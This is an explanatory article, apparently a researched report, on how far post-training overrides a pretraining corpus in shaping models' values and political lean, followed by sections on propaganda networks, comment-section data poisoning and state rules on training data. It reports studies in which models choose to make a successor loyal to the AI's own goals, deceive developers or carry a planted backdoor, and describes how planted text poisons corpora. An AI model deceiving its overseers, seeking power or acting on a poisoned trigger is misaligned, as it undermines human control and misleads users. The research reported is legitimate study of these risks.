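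R = (B after − A after) / (B before − A before)

A ratio of 1 means that the whole difference between the models survived post-training, and 0 means that post-training erased it. A ratio above 1 means that the difference grew. A negative ratio means that the model that scored higher before post-training now scores lower.

A fuller experiment also varies the post-training, which gives a two-by-two design. Suppose the columns about immigration mostly oppose it in one corpus and mostly favour it in the other. The researchers post-train one copy of each base model on answers friendly to immigration and another copy on hostile answers. In this invented example, scores run from −1 (opposed to immigration) to +1 (in favour).

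| Columns in the corpus | Before post-training | After friendly post-training | After hostile post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly against | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Mostly in favour | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

The gap between the corpora is 0.40 before post-training and 0.10 after either friendly or hostile post-training, so the retention ratio is 0.25. Switching from friendly to hostile post-training moves each model by 0.90, nine times the gap that remains between the corpora.

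People who ask whether post-training "overrides" the corpus may be asking whether it erases the gap between the models, or whether it influences them more than the corpus does. The retention ratio can be high even when post-training has most of the influence. If the gap had stayed at 0.40, the ratio would be 1 and the corpus's effect would have lasted fully, yet post-training could still have moved both models by 0.90. The design can also show that the effects of the corpus and post-training depend on each other, for example if the gap remains after friendly post-training but disappears after hostile post-training.

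The ratio means little when the difference before post-training is close to zero, and base models are hard to question. It also depends on the scale used to measure the difference. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares two OLMo 2 models, only one of which had seen certain documents during midtraining, and measures the traces those documents left. After identical SFT, 70 per cent of the effect remained, and after preference optimisation, 90 per cent. At the end of the full recipe, about 90 per cent remained, but only 77 per cent when the effect was expressed relative to the variation between documents. A trace of having seen a document isn't a value, but the result makes it hard to argue that ordinary post-training removes all the effects of earlier training.

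Most experiments on values fill in only part of the two-by-two table.

### How fine-tuning data changed answers on immigration

The best-documented case for post-training comes from Bhatia and colleagues. They took four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3, and fine-tuned each on two public datasets. These were WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a language model. The researchers saved copies of each model throughout training and asked every copy 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each. The questions came from prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o classified the stance of each answer, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 92 of a sample of 100 answers.

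Training on the two datasets moved the models toward different stances on immigration. In the smaller Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

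These shifts match the answers in each dataset. Among the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3 per cent were neutral, while 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Nobody had built either dataset to teach a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is so neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, OpenAI's decision about how its assistant should handle controversy influenced Llama and Qwen through data collected for another purpose.

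Preference optimisation on two standard datasets usually changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes "minimal", which seems to understate them. One method, SimPO, raised support for immigration by 0.18 and support on climate change by 0.27, both more than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced. Direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by only 0.02, but it also raised opposition by 0.10 and reduced neutral answers by 0.12.

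The researchers attribute the weak effect to the data. In most of the standard pairs, the better and the worse answer take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they generated answers with opposite stances to 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as better, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53. When they marked the opposing answers as better, the model moved only partway, because the method keeps it close to what it learned in supervised fine-tuning. An older method, PPO, penalises any departure from the fine-tuned model and hardly moved it in either direction. A developer can therefore change a model's politics at this stage, but has to supply pairs that disagree about politics.

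In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions. The two versions of each model behaved similarly on tests of refusing harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and choosing well in dilemmas. The post attributes most of these properties to "the combination of pretraining and SFT", but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

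Bhatia and colleagues cannot settle this either, because they did not vary the pretraining and leave that question to later work. Llama and Qwen had different pretraining corpora and moved the same way when fine-tuned on the same data. But if those corpora lean alike, as the open ones do, SFT had little difference to erase. The speed of the shift is also less telling than it looks, because a base model is still learning to answer questions at all in the first few hundred steps. Part of the jump may come from GPT-4o having proper answers to classify for the first time.

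### Moving a finished model with a few hundred examples

Another argument for post-training is that a small amount of it can change a finished model. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) reports that 100 politically slanted examples shifted a model's lean on topics the examples did not cover, even when they made up only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5 shifted more easily than the smaller Llama 2. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) puts the number of examples needed at two to three dozen.

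The examples needn't look political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One version learned from answers that favoured free markets, another from left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were dry and factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The first version then moved to the right on crime, the environment and cultural taste, and the second moved to the left. Even 100 questions about music had an effect, where the right-coded answers were country music and the left-coded answers were pop, indie and hip-hop.

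Part of the change was a general loss of restraint. Even the version trained on free-market economics scored 0.31 on a test of extreme left-wing views, close to the left-leaning version's 0.37 and well above the baseline's 0.11. But a loss of restraint doesn't easily explain the matched shifts across ordinary topics.

Although 200 examples can redirect a model trained on trillions of tokens, the corpus probably still shapes the result. Nothing in the 200 examples links free markets to views on crime, so the model must already have associated the two. Graham and colleagues checked this by showing the unmodified model five of the training examples in its prompt, and its answers shifted in the same direction, though less far. The model most likely learned the association from text in which the same people hold both views. If so, the fine-tuner picks one position and the corpus determines which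 others come with it.

Later training may move a model easily without erasing the differences between models trained on different corpora. The same 200 examples could push two models equally far to the right and leave the gap between them unchanged.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, changing the corpus and holding post-training fixed. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. Their results concern how AI systems behave, not party politics.

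They built four corpora. The first was ordinary web text. They removed documents about AI or about hostile machines in fiction from the second, using a word list that matched 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. They added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, to the third and fourth, amounting to about 1 per cent of the text. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in the third corpus and badly in the fourth.

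The test gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31 per cent, adding bad examples raised it to 51 per cent, and adding good examples lowered it to 9 per cent.

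The researchers generated the synthetic documents from the test scenarios, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each scenario, so the 9 per cent could reflect nearly memorised answers. They therefore also tested on 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents. On these, the good documents lowered bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent. The additional questions cover the same kinds of danger, so this result shows generalisation to new scenarios but doesn't show generalisation to new subjects.

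All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation as the OLMo 3 assistant, but not its final reinforcement learning. When the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the model given good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Because the post-training was identical, the 25-point gap can only come from the corpus or from chance, and it is very large for chance. But Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at about $35,000 each, so they could not measure how much two runs on the same text would differ.

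The model trained on bad examples behaved slightly worse than the baseline before post-training, but afterwards it made bad choices only 21 per cent of the time under the same prompt, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline. Tice and colleagues, citing earlier work on toxic text, suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it more precisely. The result could also be a quirk of a single run. The model had already begun improving early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples, and the researchers have no explanation for that. Whatever the cause, someone who added this text throughout pretraining to sabotage the assistant would have made it better behaved than if they had done nothing.

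### How much of the difference survived

Tice and colleagues do not calculate a retention ratio, but their tables contain the figures needed to do so. The base models' prompt called them an artificial intelligence, so the closest match after post-training is the prompt "You are an AI assistant", rather than the one about being helpful, honest and harmless. The differences below are in percentage points of bad choices, relative to the model trained on ordinary text.

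| Added text | Difference before | Difference after | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples throughout | 35.5 | 28.6 | 0.81 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 38.7 | 20.8 | 0.54 |
| Good examples in a short stage after midtraining | 43.8 | 26.6 | 0.61 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 22.5 | 5.8 | 0.26 |
| Bad examples in a short stage after midtraining | 28.8 | 6.5 | 0.23 |

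With the other prompts, the ratio falls as low as 0.61 for good examples throughout pretraining and 0.28 for good examples only in midtraining. For bad examples throughout pretraining, it is about −2.3. The exact number means little because the difference before post-training was just 6 points, but the change of sign is the same awkward result as before.

Post-training removed more of the effect of bad examples than of good ones, as one would expect from training meant to produce a well-behaved assistant. But the OLMo 3 recipe barely targeted the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples mostly concern toxic language and dangerous requests from users, whereas the test scenarios concern AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The ratio of 0.81 therefore shows how much of the effect survives when post-training is mainly about other things. The ratio could be far lower if a developer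 set out to remove the same tendency.

How much later training overrides the corpus also varies between traits in the same models. Tice and colleagues gave the models a personality test for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The base models scored differently from one another, but post-training removed most of those differences.

### Whether the text has to come early

If text near the end of pretraining is enough to shape a model's values, a company could adjust them cheaply, without starting again. Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone provides most of the benefit of good examples. In their results after post-training, it produced between 49 and 81 per cent of the improvement gained from good examples throughout pretraining, depending on the prompt. A later stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, produced over 90 per cent of that improvement with every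 prompt.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about values. The researchers had a language model write first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents in a corpus, judging each document by a written set of principles they call a constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was not. The same marker came before each comment and, later, before the assistant's answers, so the model trained on this corpus learned from text in the assistant's voice from the start. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55 per cent of the text.

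The researchers trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens:

- One learned from ordinary text, with no comments.
- One learned from the same text but not from its harmful documents.
- One met the comments throughout pretraining.
- One met them only in midtraining.
- One met them throughout and then again in midtraining.

The early-comment and late-comment versions were trained on the same tokens, so only the timing of the comments differed. All five versions then received the same supervised fine-tuning.

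Timing mattered most on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The version with early comments took the risky option 19 points less often than the version with late ones, which did no better than the model trained on ordinary text. The two versions with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest. The advantage of early comments was only about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, so an experiment at that scale could easily have missed it.

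Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Added text | Documents about how AI systems behave | The assistant's own comments on ordinary documents |
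| Amount when added late | About a tenth of the amount added throughout | The same as when added early |
| Post-training | General-purpose SFT and preference optimisation | SFT written to match the comments |
| Test | Dangers that the added text describes | Moral dilemmas that the added text does not target |

Differences between the tests are the most likely source of the disagreement. Late text may be enough to teach a behaviour it describes directly, such as not deceiving developers or not helping with a harmful request, while a general change in priorities may take longer. That would also explain why late comments were enough against jailbreaks. This is a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways. The retention ratios from Tice and colleagues also slightly favour early text (0.81 against 0.54), but their early version had ten times as much text.

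Minder and colleagues also varied the post-training, so their study comes closest to a full two-by-two experiment. In one version of the SFT data, a model had rewritten the answers to follow the constitution. The other version kept the original answers to the same prompts. Early comments gave an advantage on the moral dilemmas only with the rewritten answers. Those answers had no such effect on the model trained on ordinary text, so the result required both the corpus and the post-training.

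A smaller test shows that some of what is in the corpus carries over to the assistant. The researchers removed from the SFT data every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles 21 per cent as often as it did after the full SFT, while the model trained on ordinary text never cited them.

This dependence on matching affects who has power over the model's values. A company that controls both stages can write them to fit each other, while someone who controls only the corpus has to hope that the post-training team's choices happen to bring out the values the model learned from it.

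### Effects that wash out and effects that reappear

The effects of smaller additions can fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After 2,500 examples of ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the two models scored 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000 examples, their scores were almost the same, at 52.2 and 51.7 per cent.

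The experiment compares two ways of teaching the same value, so the vanished gap doesn't prove that the value was lost. The documents also contained 27 times as many relevant tokens. After further SFT, the animal-welfare model still showed significantly more compassion towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their result conflicts with that of Tice and colleagues. They suspect the order of training is the reason, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. The quantity probably matters as well, because they used about 5 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used 500 million even in midtraining.

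Other work supports the idea that early learning resists later change. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviours learned in pretraining were hard to remove with post-training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account for a simplified model. In that model, mixing the later material into pretraining changes the features present when post-training begins, so the same post-training produces a different final model.

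Zhang and colleagues use "rigidity" for stances that persist whatever the prompt, and argue that ordinary instruction training fails to overwrite them. Their evidence comes largely from questioning finished models, so the stances could have come from post-training as easily as from the corpus. Zhang and colleagues also recommend further training when prompts fail, which suggests that training changes the stances more readily than prompting does.

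A difference can also go undetected after one stage of training and show up after the next. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes pairs of small OLMo 2 models that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were ordinary web text for one and safety text for the other. After identical SFT, the models matched on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. After another identical stage of post-training, their refusal rates diverged. A researcher who had stopped after SFT would have calculated a retention ratio near zero and concluded that the corpus no longer mattered.

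### Balanced answers with a partisan signal inside

Tam, who found that the assistant Llama 3.1 8B gave balanced answers on politics where its base model took sides, also looked inside both models. Each of their 32 successive layers turns text into lists of 4,096 numbers. Tam took the numbers the assistant produced for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each number a weight, to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At the eighteenth layer, the probe scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 93.5 per cent of the time.

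Tam then used the probe to score both models on the 84 unfinished sentences. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with higher scores on the Republican side, while the assistant's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan information in the model but cut the link between that information and the text the model writes.

The probe shows that the assistant can still distinguish between the parties, but not that it favours either one. Any model that can summarise a debate in Congress must be able to tell them apart. Because Tam trained the probe on the assistant, the base model's scores aren't reliable measures of partisanship, as the study acknowledges. The narrower range could partly reflect differences in how the two models represent the same sentence.

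The probe also picked up things other than opinion. Nearly all of the assistant's scores fell on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Tam traced about two thirds of the average score to where congressional tweets as a whole fall on the scale. Much of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal, numbered writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

The balanced answers matter most to an ordinary user, and by that measure post-training overrode whatever the base model had learned. But this result comes from one model trained on one corpus, and without a second version of Llama trained on different text, nobody can say whether the assistant would have been equally balanced.

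### Whether results on AI behaviour apply to politics

The strongest evidence that a corpus has lasting effects concerns how AI systems behave, whereas the best evidence for the influence of post-training comes from political stances. None of these studies reports a retention ratio for political lean, and there are reasons to expect it to be lower than the ratio for AI behavior.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking concern for animals to AI assistants raised the model's scores more than documents that discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. Documents about AI assistants describe the character that the model will later play. Most political text on the web doesn't mention AI. A newspaper column about immigration describes what the columnist thinks, and hardly anyone writes about an AI assistant's views on border controls.

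Developers also train models directly in how to answer political questions. Llama's habit of listing arguments on both sides looks like the result of training it to do so, whereas the safety data in the experiment by Tice and colleagues barely addressed the behaviour they were testing. Where post-training doesn't target a topic, such as a local dispute that no example answer covers, the corpus may keep more of its influence.

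The amount of text needed, at least, is manageable. In the sample of Dolma 3 that Ceron and colleagues classified, 3.84 per cent of documents leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right. Adding right-leaning documents equal to 1 per cent of the corpus, about the share that Tice and colleagues used, would cut the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 1.77 to roughly 1.2. The change might well show in the base model, but whether it would show in the assistant depends on the SFT data, which in OLMo 3 leans further left than the corpus.

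## Who has tried to steer models through their training text

A developer can add documents amounting to 1 per cent of its own corpus whenever it likes, but anyone else has to get them in through the open web, or persuade or compel the developer to include them. People have tried all of these methods. Outsiders' attempts are better documented than developers' because they leave text where researchers can count it.

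### Text planted in comment sections

A stranger who wants to influence a model doesn't know which web pages its developer will use, or which will pass the filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a person would succeed by posting in public comment sections. They tested this on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real websites.

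The estimate multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4 per cent had comments. When a standard program extracted the readable text from those pages, it kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments. Only 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, the OLMo 3 corpus. Of these filters, general rules on things like length and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of pages, the language checks passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of what remained. Overall, about 0.13 per cent of attempts would reach the corpus.

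The filters removed most of the planted text, but only because they remove most pages. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2 per cent. The filters score each page as a whole and don't check for manipulation. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text, or compare copies of the same page over time.

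They also point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067 per cent). This comparison assumes that someone targets every page in the archive, which nobody could do unnoticed. The estimate also relies on one developer's filters and may be too high if many sites block automated comments.

Planted text steers a model only if it enters the corpus and changes the finished assistant. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on web text that included a small amount of planted material. Some of it recommended Citroën over Renault, some Boeing over Airbus, and some Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as an unaltered model of its size, and measured how often it preferred the promoted brand on questions it had not seen. The differences below are in percentage points, for models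 whose corpus was 0.1 per cent planted text.

| Parameters | Difference before SFT | Difference after SFT | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 0.40 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 0.28 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 0.25 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 0.14 |

All five base models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it in supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the preference, while the two largest kept under 15 per cent. When the largest model was trained on a hundredth as much planted text, it learned a weaker preference and kept about a fifth of it. The remaining differences in the larger models are only a few points, measured on 20 test questions per pair of brands, so some of them may be noise.

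The SFT examples were general conversations and safety lessons with no particular connection to cars, aircraft or vaccines, but they still removed most of the preference. That counts against the idea that a tendency survives whenever post-training doesn't cover its subject. Model size can't be the whole explanation either, because the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues kept about 81 per cent of what they had learned from stories about well-behaved AI. Those stories made up ten times as much of the corpus, and they described the character the model was going to play. A preference for Citroën has no such advantage, and a stranger's opinion on immigration probably doesn't either.

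### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant political text in training data is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that automatically republish Russian propaganda in many languages. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that ten leading AI tools repeated its false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls the practice "LLM grooming" and thinks the network's articles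 are probably flooding training data.

Dougan's remark is evidence that somebody wanted to steer models through their training text, but NewsGuard's 33 per cent figure is weaker evidence that this happened. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, relied on obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it.

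In April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times each from Britain and Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (about 8 per cent) referred to a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

All 34 references came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's own questions produced 14, and questions that closely followed particular Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, produced the other 20. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to affect all kinds of question, so they conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly unreliable ones.

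That last step is doubtful, because a propagandist who knows about data voids would choose subjects that no reliable outlet covers. Alyukov and colleagues concede that somebody can create a void on purpose. Their results show that the problem is rare and confined to certain questions, but they can't show whether anyone planned it.

A much larger audit also found that models rarely repeat Kremlin propaganda. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built a program that writes questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They report in their summary, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), that fewer than 10 per cent of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were drawn from propaganda,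 and that the rate was lower still for questions drawn from ordinary news. When a model did give the Kremlin's view of events, it challenged that view more than half the time.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of 128 answers each. The Global Disinformation Index, the non-profit behind the report, deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, which helps explain the difference.

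| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers repeating the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Known Kremlin claims, both broad and narrow | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news on Ukraine | Under 10% |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | About 70% |

The audits define repetition differently, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the difference between them seems to come from the subjects tested. Models rarely repeat Kremlin claims in response to ordinary questions about the war, but often do when asked about obscure rumours.

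None of the four audits tested whether the Pravda network's text had entered a training corpus. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has usually just found that page through a web search. Sadeghi and Blachez refer to "retrieved data", and GDI attributes its results to search and suggests a list of sites for models to exclude. Excluding those sites works immediately for a search tool but does not change what a model has already learned from their text.

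### Russian propaganda in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the network's English site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects this to "almost certainly" skew future models, but the count doesn't support that much confidence. Each monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up about 0.002 per cent of it before any filtering. The share could be much higher on subjects that few other sites discuss, or in languages with little text online.

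DFRLab then tried to find out whether a model had learned such material. It gave the opening sentence of a known article to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and checked whether the model continued it word for word. The test cannot settle the matter for the Pravda network, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Older material gave mixed results:

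- The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times.
- It also completed a press release from the English channel of Chinese state television.
- It reproduced nothing from a news site run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

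A model does not necessarily learn a text that is in Common Crawl, and 17 copies of one article can be easier to detect in its output than thousands of separate pages. The RT article may have entered the training data because other sites found it newsworthy, or because nobody at Meta thought to exclude RT. As with the Chinese state phrases, the model's ability to recite the article doesn't show that the article affected its answers.

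The fear that a small amount of planted text is enough to steer a model comes largely from an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In it, about 250 documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare phrase, in models of different sizes. Nothing else in the corpus uses the trigger phrase, so no other text counteracts the planted documents. But 250 documents making a claim about Ukraine may have very little effect, because the model is also trained on everything else in the corpus about Ukraine.

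Wikipedia is another possible route, because developers tend to use all of it and repeat it during training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. A link alone adds no Pravda text to a corpus, but a Wikipedia editor could summarise the linked article as fact, and the model could learn from that summary.

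### China's limits on training data

Governments can also give orders directly to developers instead of trying to influence models through the open web. China has gone furthest. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawfully obtained training data and to improve its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. They also ban content that incites people to overthrow the state and require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures set no numerical thresholds. A provider that discovers illegal output must take steps that include correcting the model through further training.

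The numbers are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025.

| What the standard covers | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Each source of data | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Each type of data, such as text in one language | At least two sources, each supplying 1% or more |
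| Spot check of the training data by hand | At least 4,000 random items, 96% of them clean |
| Automated spot check | At least 10% of the data, 98% of it clean |

Providers must also filter all their training data before use, with tools such as keyword lists and classifiers. If they train on foreign data, they have to combine it in the same batch with a "reasonable proportion" of data from China, though the standard doesn't define "reasonable."

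"Illegal and unhealthy" content means 29 kinds of risk listed in a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic requirements for generative AI services. Many governments would object to some of this material, such as incitement to terrorism. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes in the introduction to its translation of the draft training-data rules, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, that the rules' idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light.

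Ceron and colleagues found that only about 5.4 per cent of documents in open Western corpora take a political side. Because the hand check has a 4 per cent allowance, a developer could leave most political text in such a corpus and still pass, if it ignored the duty to filter everything first.

The limit on each source probably matters more. If 6 per cent of a foreign newspaper's articles criticise the Party, the developer has to drop the whole newspaper, including its football reports and recipes. The limit also gives developers good reason to avoid any source that might exceed it.

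It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these rules. China classes both documents as recommended standards. The companion standard mainly concerns services that can influence public opinion, and officials use it when such services file for approval, so ignoring it could put approval at risk. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), its translation of that final standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the training-data standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

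### Where Chinese models get their political answers

Chinese assistants almost certainly favour their government. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes a NewsGuard audit of five of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The models repeated or failed to correct false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media 60 per cent of the time. The audit used only ten claims, and it doesn't show whether the answers resulted from the training corpus, post-training or a filter added to the finished product.

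The rules give developers a reason to work on all of these. A technical document of February 2024, on which the companion standard builds, sets targets for a model's answers as well as its training text. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of another bank, which includes questions on China's political system, history and culture. A developer would struggle to pass both tests by deleting text, because a model trained on nothing about Chinese politics could not answer the permitted questions well. Training the model on example answers that show which questions to refuse, and how to answer the rest, is a far more direct method.

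The best public evidence that DeepSeek steered its R1 model in post-training comes from another company's work to reverse it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, trained R1 further on examples covering about 300 subjects that it believed China censored. The model then discussed subjects it had previously avoided, such as the consequences of Taiwanese independence. This should have been hard if R1's original corpus had lacked the relevant facts. Perplexity's examples could have supplied some of them, but the examples were few compared with that corpus. DeepSeek had probably taught R1 to avoid things it already knew.

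Besides refusing, a model can answer at length in flattering words, and Perplexity's work is weaker evidence of where that habit starts. R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o almost as reliably in English as in Chinese, which is hard to attribute to the Chinese press alone. But the corpus may still set the tone of a Chinese model's answers when it doesn't refuse. To separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training, a researcher could question the published base versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models alongside the assistants. A stronger test would train one model on a filtered Chinese corpus and another on an unfiltered one, then give both the same post-training. No company has published such a test.

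### The American order against "woke" AI

The United States government has tried to influence models as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts, and it must be neutral, which the order defines partly as not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

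Both principles apply to a model's answers. The word "intentionally" also seems to exclude most of a corpus's influence on a model. If a model leans left because its developer used the same web pages as everyone else, nobody encoded the lean intentionally. The order allows a company to show neutrality by disclosing its system prompt (the instructions it places before every conversation), specifications or test results, and it tells officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can.

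The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. Agencies must obtain some basic documents from sellers, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model, its system or its data. They may also ask for more, including what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects the accuracy of the model's answers. The guidance doesn't specify what a developer must include in a corpus or remove from it. Unlike the disclosure laws in Europe and California, it binds only companies that want to sell to the government. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a limit on political lean comparable to China's 5 per cent.

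The order's main example also involves an error that came from later tuning rather than the training text. The example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, which Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where that made no sense. It could correct the error without changing the training text.

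A company that wanted to satisfy such a buyer would therefore probably start with the model's instructions and post-training. It could even offer the government a separate version of the model. It is unknown whether the order has changed any training corpus.

### Vance's accusation and the replies

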